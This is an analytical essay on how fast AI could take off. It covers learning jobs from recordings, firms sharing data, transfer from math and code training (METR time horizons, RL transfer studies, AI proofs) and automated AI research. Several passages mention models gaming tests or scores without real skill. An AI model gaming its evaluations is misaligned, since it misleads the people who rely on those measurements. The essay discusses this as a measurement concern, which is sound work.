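Researchers probably don't need to test a learning algorithm on every job in the economy to know whether it's a good one, but they do need test problems that are difficult in the same ways as those jobs. A strategy game can teach a system to deal with delayed rewards and opponents who hide their plans. But almost all digital tasks let the learner start again after a disaster, and an algorithm chosen only on such tasks may take risks that would be intolerable in a hospital. Davidson's few real-world tests are therefore more important than he suggests. AI companies can find some of those tests in their own operations, since they already hire people, buy equipment and run data centers. This makes a completely isolated AI lab unlikely.

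Real-world tests take time, however. Testing whether an algorithm can learn a job in four months takes four months. A company could test many algorithms at once, but three rounds in sequence would take a year.

### What 300 years of recordings would contain

Davidson estimates that data for most jobs would take only months to gather if the world cooperated. For each job, 1,000 people could record their screens and wear head cameras for four months, which would give AI 300 years of experience. The exact figure is about 333 years, or 690,000 hours of work at 40 hours a week.

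The cost would not be prohibitive either. Teaching AI 1,000 kinds of job would involve a million people, and paying each of them $10,000 would cost $10 billion. Transformer reports that AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on external data. Davidson accepts that skills specific to one role would take longer to learn, because AI would have to follow the only person who has them.

But 1,000 people working for four months is very different from one person working for 333 years. The longer a task takes, the fewer complete examples the recordings contain:

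| Length of task | Complete examples from 1,000 people in four months |
|---|---|
| One hour | about 690,000 |
| One day | about 87,000 |
| One week | about 17,000 |
| One month | 4,000 |
| One year | none |

If an AI needs 10,000 examples to learn a lawyer's work, as in Cotra's illustration, four months of recordings would be enough for tasks that take a week but not for tasks that take a month. For lawsuits that last two years, the recordings would cover every stage, because different lawyers would be at different points in their cases, but no single recording would show how a decision in the first month affected the verdict. Court files and company accounts could supply some of the outcomes, but usually not the reasoning that led to them.

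Reed also told Transformer that even if every employee at TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, wore a camera and narrated their work, AI companies would first need months of recordings. He expects the first round to fail, and says that learning to use this new kind of data would take still longer. He thinks delays like these could lengthen a takeoff by several years. If each round took four months of recording and two of training and testing, three rounds would take eighteen months. Some rounds could reuse old recordings, though, which would make them much quicker.

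Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for leading AI developers, told Transformer that recordings of experts are probably too unstructured for current methods. His work depends on a small supply of specialists, and he warns that going too fast produces "slop". This is useful evidence about AI in 2026, but Davidson's forecast is about the period after a software intelligence explosion, when algorithms might learn from messy recordings as well as an apprentice does.

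Recordings also show only what happened after other people's actions, a weakness that better algorithms would not remove. Suppose a system copies an expert and makes a mistake in 1% of its steps. If each mistake leads to a situation that the expert never got into, the recordings won't show how to recover. The system then gets through 10 steps without trouble about 90% of the time, but through 100 steps only 37% of the time. If it can recover from nine out of ten mistakes, it gets through 100 steps about 90% of the time. Recordings of beginners would help, because beginners get into trouble more often. But the AI will also make mistakes that no person makes, and it can learn to recover from those only by making them, in a simulation or on the job.

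Machines can do some of this practice without waiting for customers. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 463*, describes ENPIRE, NVIDIA software that lets physical robots run the same loop of autonomous experiments as software agents. A robot that drops a cup gets real feedback on its action. Each trial still takes as long as the physical action does, but a company can run more trials at once by buying more robots.

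Once an AI system is good enough for someone to employ it, it could gain experience very quickly. If 10,000 copies worked for a month and shared what they learned, they would gain over 800 years of firsthand experience. This is the best reason to doubt that learning through deployment has to be slow. Pooling experience works well for bookkeeping, where errors soon come to light and are easy to correct. It works badly when a single error can kill someone, because nobody would put 10,000 beginners to work at once. A month of work also can't show what a decision leads to after five years.

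Recordings also mostly teach AI to do what people already do. A system that learned from 1,000 surgeons could combine their best habits and might outdo any of them, but to invent a better operation it would eventually have to try something none of them had done. So even if Davidson is right about how fast AI could learn most jobs, superintelligence would require more, because it means far surpassing the best people in nearly every field.

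### Preferences that nobody has expressed yet

Reed's most speculative argument is that some data can't exist until people act. For example, whether customers will like a new product depends on choices they haven't made yet. He argues that no data center could simulate those choices, because even a better search couldn't find information that doesn't exist yet. He calls this a Hayekian point, after the economist Friedrich Hayek, and acknowledges in a footnote that Ludwig von Mises made it first. Both economists argued against central planning on the grounds that planners need the information that market prices provide.

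He illustrates this with Twilight Imperium, a strategy game that takes about twelve hours. He spends weeks planning for each game, and within five minutes his plans are unrelated to what the other players are doing. He expects much the same to happen to the plans of a superintelligence that has just left its data center.

This is a good argument against detailed plans made in isolation, but a weaker one against superior skill. Human founders don't know what customers will want either. They guess, offer something for sale and see whether people buy it. An AI could do the same, and would only have to guess better or adjust faster to outdo them. The original argument was about planners who wanted to replace the market, whereas an AI that buys and sells can see prices like everyone else. Strong Twilight Imperium players presumably have their plans ruined too, and win because they are better at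 making new ones.

How much the missing information slows AI down depends on the market. An online shop needs about 62,000 visitors to test reliably whether a new page raises the share of them who buy something from 5% to 5.5%, and a large shop might get that many in an hour. A company that sells to twenty customers a year could never run that test. For many skills, such as calculating whether a bridge will stand, customers' preferences hardly matter.

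Narayanan doubts that "running a successful company" is a fixed skill, since it means doing better than other companies, which can use the same AI. Reed credits the researcher Herbie Bradley with the related point that the tasks in an economy change in response to AI. If AI takes over the routine half of a job, recordings from the previous year no longer match the job. This favors continuous learning at work over Davidson's single round of recording, though an AI that needs few examples to learn would also keep up more easily.

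### Would companies share what they know?

Davidson is more confident that AI could learn from organizations' data than that organizations would allow it. A company's knowledge often protects it from rivals, and it loses that protection if it trains an AI that those rivals can also use. He notes that AI suppliers currently win business customers by promising never to train on their data.

Davidson gives two reasons why companies might agree anyway. The AI developer could pay more than the company's entire expected profit, because an AI trained on the company's knowledge would create value across the whole economy. Or the two could sign an exclusive deal, in which the AI learns from the company's data and works only for that company. Davidson finds the second reason more convincing. But exclusive deals would give up much of the speed he is counting on, as he partly acknowledges. If twenty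 insurers each train a separate AI, none of those systems can learn from the other nineteen companies' recordings.

In a footnote, Davidson describes how a sale could fail even if everyone stood to gain. Three companies in the sandwich industry, which make bread, butter and cheese, each earn $1 a year. If all three sell their knowledge to an AI company, the industry's profits rise to $9. If only two sell, profits rise to $5, but the third company controls the one missing ingredient and takes $4 of that. The two sellers are left with $1 between them, less than the $2 they earned before. If all three are about to sell for $3 each, any one of them can hope to get $4 by holding out.

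That hope depends on the other two selling first. The AI company could offer contracts that take effect only if all three sign, so a company that held out would go on earning $1. The three might still argue over how to divide the $9, and arranging such contracts would be harder with 3,000 companies than with three. Davidson isn't sure how realistic the example is.

He also expects some delays from employees who don't want to train their replacements, from privacy law and from managers who are slow to adopt anything new. He doesn't think privacy law is a strong barrier, since companies already let cloud providers process sensitive data and could train an AI without the data leaving their own systems. He argues that in a competitive industry, one company that adopts AI will pressure the rest to follow.

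Davidson guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the software intelligence explosion. That is plausible for on-screen work that shows results within weeks, if learning algorithms by then match human sample efficiency. But a year leaves little time for failed rounds of training, slow negotiations or jobs whose consequences take years to appear. One reader of his article agreed that learning algorithms generalize further than trained models, but gave more weight to the time needed to gather data in each field and fit AI into organizations. The guess also excludes public hospitals, courts and armies, where managers reluctant to adopt AI face no competitors, at least in peacetime.

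## How far do skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to other work?

AI companies have trained models intensively on math and code for about two years, so any large carry-over to other work should have started to show. METR's results are a good place to look, because METR tests the same leading models on tasks with checkable answers and on tasks that only an experienced person can judge.

### METR's tests of both kinds of work

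To estimate a model's time horizon on checkable work, METR fits a curve to show how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. A simple form of the curve is:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{c}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a skilled person needs for a task, $h$ is the model's time horizon, and $c$ sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the model succeeds half the time. If $c$ is 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon completes about 96% of one-hour tasks and 40% of 40-hour tasks.

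*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reports that horizons on METR's tasks, mostly software tasks, are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimization, they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

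METR needed harder tasks because the old ones had become almost too easy for models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. By March the best model had a time horizon of about 12 hours, but Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In January she had predicted 24 hours for the end of the year, and by March she thought that much too low. The new figure of 27 hours comes from harder tasks, so although it is close to her January forecast, we can't use it to judge which of her two views was right.

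The growth rate of METR's time horizons is better established than their length. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, which could put the 27-hour figure anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The reanalysis also couldn't rule out that METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, which would make recent progress look slower than it was. The doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR expanded its old set from 170 tasks to 228, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

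Multiplying the length of tasks AI can do by a given factor is also harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. This makes some of the earlier progress less impressive, but not the progress since early 2025, which was all above 30 minutes.

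Models do much worse on METR's tests when there is no answer key. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two tests of judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and considered none useful. Designing a good evaluation requires deciding what is worth measuring and foreseeing how a model could score well without having the skill, and no program can check whether a designer has done either well. In the other test, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

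That second test probably used a dataset called Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, which METR (2026) had already used in September to assess Claude Opus 5.5 before its release. According to *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), the dataset contains 287 positions and 763 critiques of them, all written by people. A human rater scored each critique on seven qualities, including its strength, its clarity and whether it addresses the core of the position. A model scores the same critiques and loses marks for differing from the rater, even when the rater is wrong, so the test partly measures how closely the model's taste matches one person's. The verdict on evaluation design is harder to dismiss, because METR's staff design evaluations professionally and could have used good ones.

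### What the proofs of 2026 show

Mathematics shows most clearly what AI can achieve on checkable work, because a program such as Lean can verify every step of a formal proof. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, recalls that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and could barely solve high school competition problems in 2024. They reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025.

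In the fall of 2026, AI took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem with a million-dollar reward that asks whether the equations for flowing fluids can break down. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with the company's model Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified its 17 million lines of Lean the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

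Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, accepts that AI has progressed more in the parts of mathematics where checking matters most, such as finding counterexamples, than in inventing theories. He quotes Ord, who grants that AI systems are starting to automate proof but sees "very little evidence that they can ask powerful questions" or open up profound new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability.

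The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is good evidence that AI can solve famous problems without first being able to ask deep questions of its own. But it doesn't show that learning to prove theorems teaches AI to ask such questions. People posed the hypothesis and spent more than a century finding out how much depended on it, so they had already done much of the work of judging what was worth proving. The people involved in the proof also chose the problem, and Alpöge describes guiding the approach until Claude pulled far ahead near the end, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

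How much this matters depends on how many well-posed problems a field already has. Mathematics has thousands, and AI could work on them for years before a shortage of good questions held it back. In a field such as management, where much of the difficulty is working out what the problem is, the shortage would hold AI back from the start. Patel expects AI research to be like mathematics, or an even better fit, because companies care more about whether a new training method works than why it works.

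### Experiments that train on one subject and test on others

Researchers can measure transfer directly by training a model on one kind of task and comparing its performance on other kinds of task before and after that training. They have done this mostly with small open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, used reinforcement learning to train two models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, on the same 48,000 math problems. Each model made about 1.6 million attempts over 200 rounds. Both got better at math, but on many of the other tests, which covered coding, knowledge, planning and general abilities, one model improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 coding problems to the training data made Qwen better at coding but did not improve its results on every test.

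To explain this, Cheng and colleagues treat solving a problem as choosing a strategy and then carrying it out. In their theory, reinforcement learning mostly changes how often a model chooses each strategy. Suppose an untrained model uses strategy A in 40% of its attempts, B in 30%, C in 20% and D in 10%, and that math training rewards A and B equally. The model ends up using only those two, in the same four-to-three proportion as before. If a suitable strategy always leads to the right answer, the effect on a new task depends entirely on which strategies suit it:

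| Strategies that work on the new task | Success before training | Success after training |
|---|---|---|
| B | 30% | 43% |
| B and C | 50% | 43% |
| C and D | 30% | 0% |

The same training can improve performance, reduce it slightly or ruin it. Real training is never this simple, but Qwen's behavior fits the general pattern. Across 240 questions, the average number of different strategies Qwen used per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the untrained model's 16 attempts at the same question. Those strategies may have been new, or the untrained model may have used them only rarely.

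Some of the transfer was substantial. On BoxNet, a type of puzzle not used in training, Qwen's success rate on a single try rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share of puzzles it solved at least once in 1,024 tries rose from 34% to 51%. Gemma also solved more of the puzzles given 1,024 tries, but its success rate on a single try fell.

Skills can also transfer mostly in one direction. In *When Domains Interact*, a 2026 study, researchers trained a smaller Qwen model separately on math, science, logic and puzzles. Training on any of the four improved its math scores. Its science scores improved somewhat after training on other subjects, but its logic and puzzle scores hardly changed unless it trained on logic or puzzles. This is plausibly because the model's earlier training had already included a lot of mathematics, so almost any practice at careful reasoning helped it use what it had learned.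 If so, math tests overstate how well skills transfer in general, and fields with little written material would benefit least.

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compared more than 20 open-weight models that were good at math and found that the gains carried over to other subjects in some models but not in others. Even between closely related tasks, the gains can be modest. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), training on some tasks in a category improved results on others in the same category by between 6.3% (arithmetic) and 11.7% (algebra). With only 50 test problems, those gains are just a few more correct answers.

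These experiments are fairly good evidence that transfer in small models is real but patchy. They are weaker evidence about leading models, which are far larger and train on a much wider range of tasks. They also don't test Davidson's claim that a learning algorithm can carry over to new work even when a trained model can't. Nearly all of the tests have answer keys, so even repeating them at full scale would mostly measure transfer from one checkable task to another. If a model gets better at logic puzzles after training on math, that is only weak evidence about whether it would get better at choosing a research topic.

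### What a passing grade leaves out

Automatic tests can establish that a program gives the right outputs, but a software project's maintainers also want readable code that follows the project's conventions. Maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that pass the automatic tests on SWE-bench, according to both Reed and *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), which gives poor code quality and broken conventions as the reasons. Maintainers also reject some code written by people, so AI's shortfall relative to human programmers is less than half. Training on the millions of review comments that open-source projects have published could reduce this shortfall.

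Problems like these can shorten time horizons by a surprising amount. Suppose that 10% of a model's otherwise successful results are unusable for reasons unrelated to task length. If $c = 1$, this halves the length of task the model can complete 80% of the time. If 15% are unusable, that length falls to a quarter of the original, and at 19% it falls to a twentieth. At 20% or more, no task is short enough for the model to succeed 80% of the time.

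This helps explain the large gap between benchmarks and real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared benchmark results with figures OpenAI and Google have published on their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, benchmarks imply a horizon 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found on real tasks with the same models, and 41 times as long as the one Google found. Naam concludes that influential forecasts badly overstate what AI can do.

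The comparison has two weaknesses. Naam's benchmark figures are conversions from Epoch AI's index of capabilities, not horizons that METR measured. And on the arithmetic above, a 33-fold gap could arise if about 19% of results on real tasks were unusable however long the task was, so the gap doesn't mean that AI is 33 times worse at real work. Some of those failures may not be the model's fault, because some of the tasks people give AI may be impossible as stated, an objection Naam discusses. But a tool that fails on one real task in five, including short ones, still needs someone to check everything it does, and Naam is right that a benchmark horizon of many hours can hide this.

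Models can also be unreliable on questions with checkable answers. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% of questions right on a single try, but on average they were consistent on 86% of groups, meaning they answered all four variants correctly four times each.

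A model that made mistakes at random on 3% of tries would meet the standard of sixteen correct answers in a row only 61% of the time. The models did better because their mistakes cluster on particular questions. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, so taking the most common of several answers wouldn't have helped with those.

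The exam favors people by design. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had gotten wrong, and only groups whose original question at least three of four people had answered correctly. Even so, people got 91% of those original questions right, which is below the best models' scores on a single try. Errors in visual perception made up 73% of the models' wrong answers, whereas people found the picture questions easiest and had more trouble with logic. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon spent more effort on reasoning, its consistency rose from 55% to 98% on math and algorithms but only from 67% to 70% on vision. Longer reasoning is one of the main things models gain from training on math and code, but here it barely helped with vision.

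### Why transfer and direct training look alike

Suppose a developer talks mostly about math and code for a year, then releases a model that is much better than the last at drafting contracts. Skill at proofs may have carried over to legal reasoning, or the developer may have hired two hundred lawyers to write and grade practice contracts. The test score would be the same either way, but the implications for takeoff are almost opposite. If the skill carried over, improvement on checkable tasks may spread to other fields with little extra work, whereas if it came from the lawyers, every further field needs its own experts.

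Cotra points out in a debate with Narayanan that testing whether skills transfer requires knowing what a model was trained on, which outsiders don't know. This is the main reason nobody has used published results to settle their dispute.

Poor results are just as ambiguous. METR's models may have failed to design useful evaluations because programming skill transfers badly to research judgment. Or they may have had the ability but never learned what METR's staff look for, which a few dozen graded examples might fix. A high score on a checkable task may also come more from training on very similar tasks than from broad coding skill, in which case there was less skill to transfer.

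An AI company could remove much of the ambiguity by choosing a few kinds of work in advance, keeping everything related to them out of reinforcement learning, and publishing how performance on them changed as training on math and code increased. Removing such material from the text a model first learns from would be expensive, but it matters less, because that text changes little from one model to the next and couldn't explain a large improvement. Cheng and colleagues ran roughly this experiment on small models. Running it on a leading model, with human judges in place of answer keys, would be more useful than all of the indirect evidence here.

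### A steady lag or a widening gap

AI is clearly worse at work that is hard to check, but the speed of takeoff depends more on whether AI is improving at that work as fast as at the rest. Suppose we take Naam's 33-fold gap at face value, and horizons on benchmarks double every 3.6 months. If horizons on real work double equally fast, they are five doublings, or about 18 months, behind. Superintelligence would arrive that much later than the benchmarks suggest, but takeoff would be no slower. If horizons on real work take twice as long to double, the gap grows to more than 100-fold within a year, and broad ability keeps falling further behind skill at software.

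The evidence is mixed. Naam finds that OpenAI's horizon on internal tasks grew far more slowly between June and October than benchmarks would predict. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress has sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that harder-to-check work may not have seen the same speed-up. Both results suggest a widening gap between checkable tasks and other work. But Naam's finding covers only four months, and staff tend to give better models harder work. Cotra sees the same problem in a proposal to track the share of live issues that AI resolves on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Once AI can handle one type of issue, people use it for all issues of that type, so the remaining issues are those AI can't solve. Measured success could then stay flat while ability rises.

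Other evidence suggests the gap is closing. According to Newsroom America, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 have reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, which seems odd if some were above the bar, but the bar may be lower than their standard for something they would use. The number of useful designs can also stay at zero while quality steadily improves, so it is weak evidence about the trend. Vision is catching up too. Consistency on the picture questions in Humanity's First Exam rose from 31% to 62% between versions 5.1 and 5.2 of Anthropic's Claude Fable, and from 74% to 90% between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

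Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish, partly because judging the work takes so much expert time. If 10% of one model's evaluation designs were useful and 20% of its successor's were, METR would need about 200 designs from each model to detect that doubling reliably. At two hours per design, judging them all would take researchers 800 hours. A computer could grade 400 short programs in a few minutes.

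## Does AI research itself escape these limits?

Patel argues in his November essay that today's models are unusually well suited to AI research, which AI must be good at to speed up its own development. He thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers in a couple of years, possibly in only a couple of months. He then expects it to at least match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away.

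AI research avoids several of the obstacles that slow other work because it takes place mostly on computers. AI companies can also observe the research without anyone's permission. Forethought points out that when AI is weak at a research task, its developer can study exactly what goes wrong, write tests for that task and build practice environments around it. Hospitals don't give AI developers that kind of access. The remaining obstacles are research judgment, long training runs and a shortage of data once AI moves past what people know.

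### What persistent search can find

Patel describes the aim of mathematics as extending human understanding, which working through a long list of arbitrary conjectures would not do. He thinks the equivalent work in AI research would be enormously valuable, because companies care about what works and about 15 years of progress have needed little new theory. Such research rewards persistence and a wide knowledge of neighboring fields, both of which models have in abundance.

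His example is the transformer. Before the 2017 paper that introduced it, many researchers had noticed that attention, a way for a network to relate distant parts of a text, would help with parallel training and long sequences. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. A tireless searcher that had read everything might have combined the pieces as soon as they existed.

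But this example was picked with hindsight. Researchers in 2015 had many other half-developed ideas, most of them now forgotten, and the searcher would have had to tell which one mattered. Small experiments might not have helped much, because the transformer's advantage shows up mainly in large training runs.

False positives from small test runs limit the search for better training methods. Suppose AI agents propose 1,000 changes to a training method, and 10 of them would improve a full-size model. A small test run passes 8 of those 10, but it also passes 5% of the useless ones, which is about 50. The company then has 58 candidates for full-size runs, and only about one in seven would help. If the agents propose 100,000 changes instead, the company has nearly 6,000 candidates, far more than it could run at full size.

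Better judgment about which changes to try would help more than proposing more changes. If 100 of the original 1,000 changes were good, the same small test would pass 80 good ones and 45 bad ones, so nearly two thirds of the full-size runs would succeed. Companies can also test changes at intermediate sizes or combine several promising ones in one large run. These methods reduce the problem, but researchers still need to guess well, and a full-size run can take three months or more.

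### How good is AI's research judgment?

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, a test in which a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce its results. AI systems' success rate rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly perfect fifteen months later. Anthropic separates engineering, such as writing code and overseeing a training run, from research, which means deciding what to try, interpreting the result and choosing the next idea. CORE-Bench mostly tests engineering, because someone had already decided that the experiments were worth running.

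An experiment with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, came closer to research. *METR*, a short online profile of the evaluator, reports that METR gave the model an unpublished machine learning problem. The model rediscovered four of the five key insights, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 had found two. METR estimated that an experienced engineer would need between several days and a week to think of, test and implement what the model found. But the model was poor at judging which ideas were good, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions.

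That roughly matches Patel's description of a strong searcher with weak taste, and it is good evidence that search alone can find real improvements. It is weaker evidence about whether models can choose a research program, because METR picked the problem and knew it had five things to find. METR later found that none of the evaluations its models designed were useful, which also suggests that the models are better at search than at deciding what to research.

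Davidson also sees a problem with training data. Companies have abundant data on coding but much less that demonstrates good research taste, and skills learned through reinforcement learning still seem to generalize poorly. Automating AI research might therefore require recording researchers' screens, or building practice environments for most of the many different tasks they do. The recordings would contain few examples of the most important decisions. A company with 1,000 researchers could record thousands of small experiments in a month, but if it trains four flagship models a year, it learns only four times a year whether its biggest decisions were right.

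Naam's figures for real work, which came from staff at OpenAI and Google, would fit a failure rate of about one in five on even the shortest tasks. Patel's argument can still hold at that rate wherever a measurement exposes the failures. If an agent submits five changes to a training program and one is broken, it is still very useful as long as a ten-minute run shows which one to discard. A mistake in the agent's explanation of why a run failed makes it much less useful, because the next month's experiments may be based on that explanation.

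### Choosing what to measure

Cindy Wu, a critic on X, objected that improving a score is the easy part. In her view, most of the work of building AGI is turning vague goals into targets that a system can't game, and Patel had skipped it. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answers that AI research already has several such targets:

- how well a model predicts text that it hasn't seen
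- how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game
- how many open math problems it can solve
- whether a model trained only on text from before 1700 could work out general relativity

These tests differ a lot in how useful they would be to an automated researcher. Predicting unseen text is the most practical, since it gives a precise number after a run of any size. But people wrote the text, so a model gets full credit for predicting what a mediocre researcher would write next. The general relativity test is the least practical. Einstein relied on mathematics and experiments from the two centuries after 1700, so no current system would come close, and a test on which every system scores zero can't show which of two training methods is better.

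Video games are probably the best of the four, because they are cheap, they give graded results, and new ones are easy to make. The dispute is over whether fast learning in games carries over to fast learning in an office. Narayanan has said that strong transfer from games to open-ended tasks would count against his view, so he and Patel at least agree on what evidence to look for.

Patel also relies on the generality of learning algorithms. Researchers first developed reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, on high school math and simple coding problems, and people now use them for many other things. He argues that real improvements show up on many measures at once, so a researcher can notice when only one score has risen. This is a sensible defense against gaming a single test, but it works less well if all the available tests share a weakness, such as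 none lasting longer than a week.

Another critic, who uses AI at work every day, told Patel that he wasn't seeing anything like the progress in the essay. Patel largely accepts this. He says that current models are worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. Still, GPT-6 does basically everything far better than GPT-3, and he imagines automated research making that much progress in a single year. That is about six years of progress, which is among the more dramatic outcomes of Forethought's simulation, and Patel is more confident of it than the simulation justifies.

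### When there is nobody better to copy

Patel's critics also ask where the data would come from. He and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared the public text collections that developers trained on between 2019 and 2026 with the network designs of the same years. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs did. The data had improved mainly because researchers filtered it better and generated more synthetic data. Patel finds this reassuring because machine learning researchers can do both without expertise in law or biology, so automated researchers could do them too.

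The finding is less comforting given the first of Davidson's two data problems, the "human-quality ceiling". This is roughly the best data that people could easily get from human experts or from things people have built. A recording of an expert designing an experiment is near the ceiling, as is an exercise in which AI must rebuild a complex program that people wrote. So far, improvements in data quality have raised the average towards this ceiling. Filtering a million essays can select the best thousand, but it can't produce an essay better than the best one it started with. If filtering explains much of past progress, forecasts that extend that progress beyond the human level assume gains from a method that will have stopped working by then.

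To get past the ceiling set by the quality of human data, AI has to make better data itself. One way is to let a model think for a long time about a problem, train its successor to reach the same answer quickly, and repeat. This uses a lot of compute, which is scarce. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks also already goes beyond human quality, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it. So the ceiling should matter least in mathematics and programming, and most in skills such as research judgment, where someone has to recognize an answer better than their own.

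Davidson gives a good reason to think the effect is small. Data quality has already been approaching the ceiling in many areas, and if software progress hasn't slowed there, which he thinks is plausible, passing the ceiling may not slow it much either. But the clearest measurements of recent progress come from checkable tasks, so they probably wouldn't show slower improvement in research judgment.

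His other problem, the "paradigm tax", arises when AI invents something new. Today's models understand the transformer from the millions of posts, tutorials and programs they have read about it, not from the original paper. A technique that AI invents next year will have no such material. An AI could therefore match people at using existing methods but do worse than them with methods it invents.

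This depends on AI still needing more examples than people do to learn something when it first matches them at research. Davidson expects that it will, because AI can match people overall without matching them in every respect. At that stage, AI would probably make up for learning less from each example by being far faster and more numerous, and by drawing on everything it had read. Writing up the new technique would help only a little, since a model that needs thousands of varied examples would learn little from five good papers.

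AI could write the thousands of examples, but models often learn less well from artificial data than from human data, and producing it would take time and compute. Researchers could also try to make models learn from fewer examples. Or they could avoid unfamiliar techniques and keep refining the transformer, which is well covered in the models' training data. That would take the fewest resources in the short run, but it would rule out some of the best ideas.

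### Slower steps can still get shorter

Davidson concludes that both problems would slow an intelligence explosion without stopping it from accelerating. He argues that losing human data makes each step from one level of AI to the next harder by about the same amount. Each step might take 50% longer, but it would still be shorter than the one before.

The arithmetic is right if the handicap really is constant. Suppose that successive improvements would otherwise take 8, 4 and 2 months:

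| | No handicap | Every step takes 50% longer | Handicap doubles at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | 8 months | 12 months | 8 months |
| Second step | 4 months | 6 months | 8 months |
| Third step | 2 months | 3 months | 8 months |
| Total | 14 months | 21 months | 24 months |

With a constant handicap, the three steps take seven months longer in total, but each is still shorter than the last. If the handicap is instead a multiplier that starts at 1 and doubles with each step, every step takes 8 months and there is no acceleration. After three steps, the total times are too close to tell the two cases apart, but after six they would be about 24 months and 48 months.

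Halving the length of every step is an extreme speed-up, and a handicap that grows more slowly than doubling would cancel a smaller one. In the earlier growth model with $r$ at 1.6 and $\lambda$ at 0.8, each doubling of software quality took 81% as long as the last, so a handicap that grew by 23% per doubling would cancel the speed-up. With $r$ at 1.2, the median in Forethought's simulation, growth of about 10% per doubling would cancel it. Davidson's conclusion therefore holds only if the handicap is nearly constant or $r$ is well above 1.

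The paradigm tax seems more likely to grow at first and then level off than to stay constant. The first new technique will probably be a variation on the transformer, so most of what people wrote will still apply, but the fifth may build on four others that no person wrote about. The handicap has an upper limit, because AI can't lose more than all of the benefit of human writing. It should also shrink as models learn to pick up new concepts from fewer examples, and Davidson expects it to disappear once they can do this about as well as people. The tax could therefore plausibly slow AI research for a while, but it is unlikely to do so permanently.

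It is harder to predict whether the handicap from the human-quality ceiling will grow. The handicap stays constant if AI gets better at making training data as fast as the data needs to improve. It grows if, say, each new level of quality takes ten times as much thinking per example while AI becomes only three times as efficient. Nobody seems to have measured this. An AI company could do so by recording how much compute it spends generating and checking training data for each new model, and comparing that with how much the model improves.

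If training runs can't get shorter, they limit how short a step can get, whatever happens to the data. Davidson's conclusion covers only data. He says that if algorithmic progress depends on training ever larger models, $r$ might be half as large as it looks, which could very plausibly block an explosion. He counts that as a compute limit.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, provides some direct evidence of whether AI speeds up AI research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the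 use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

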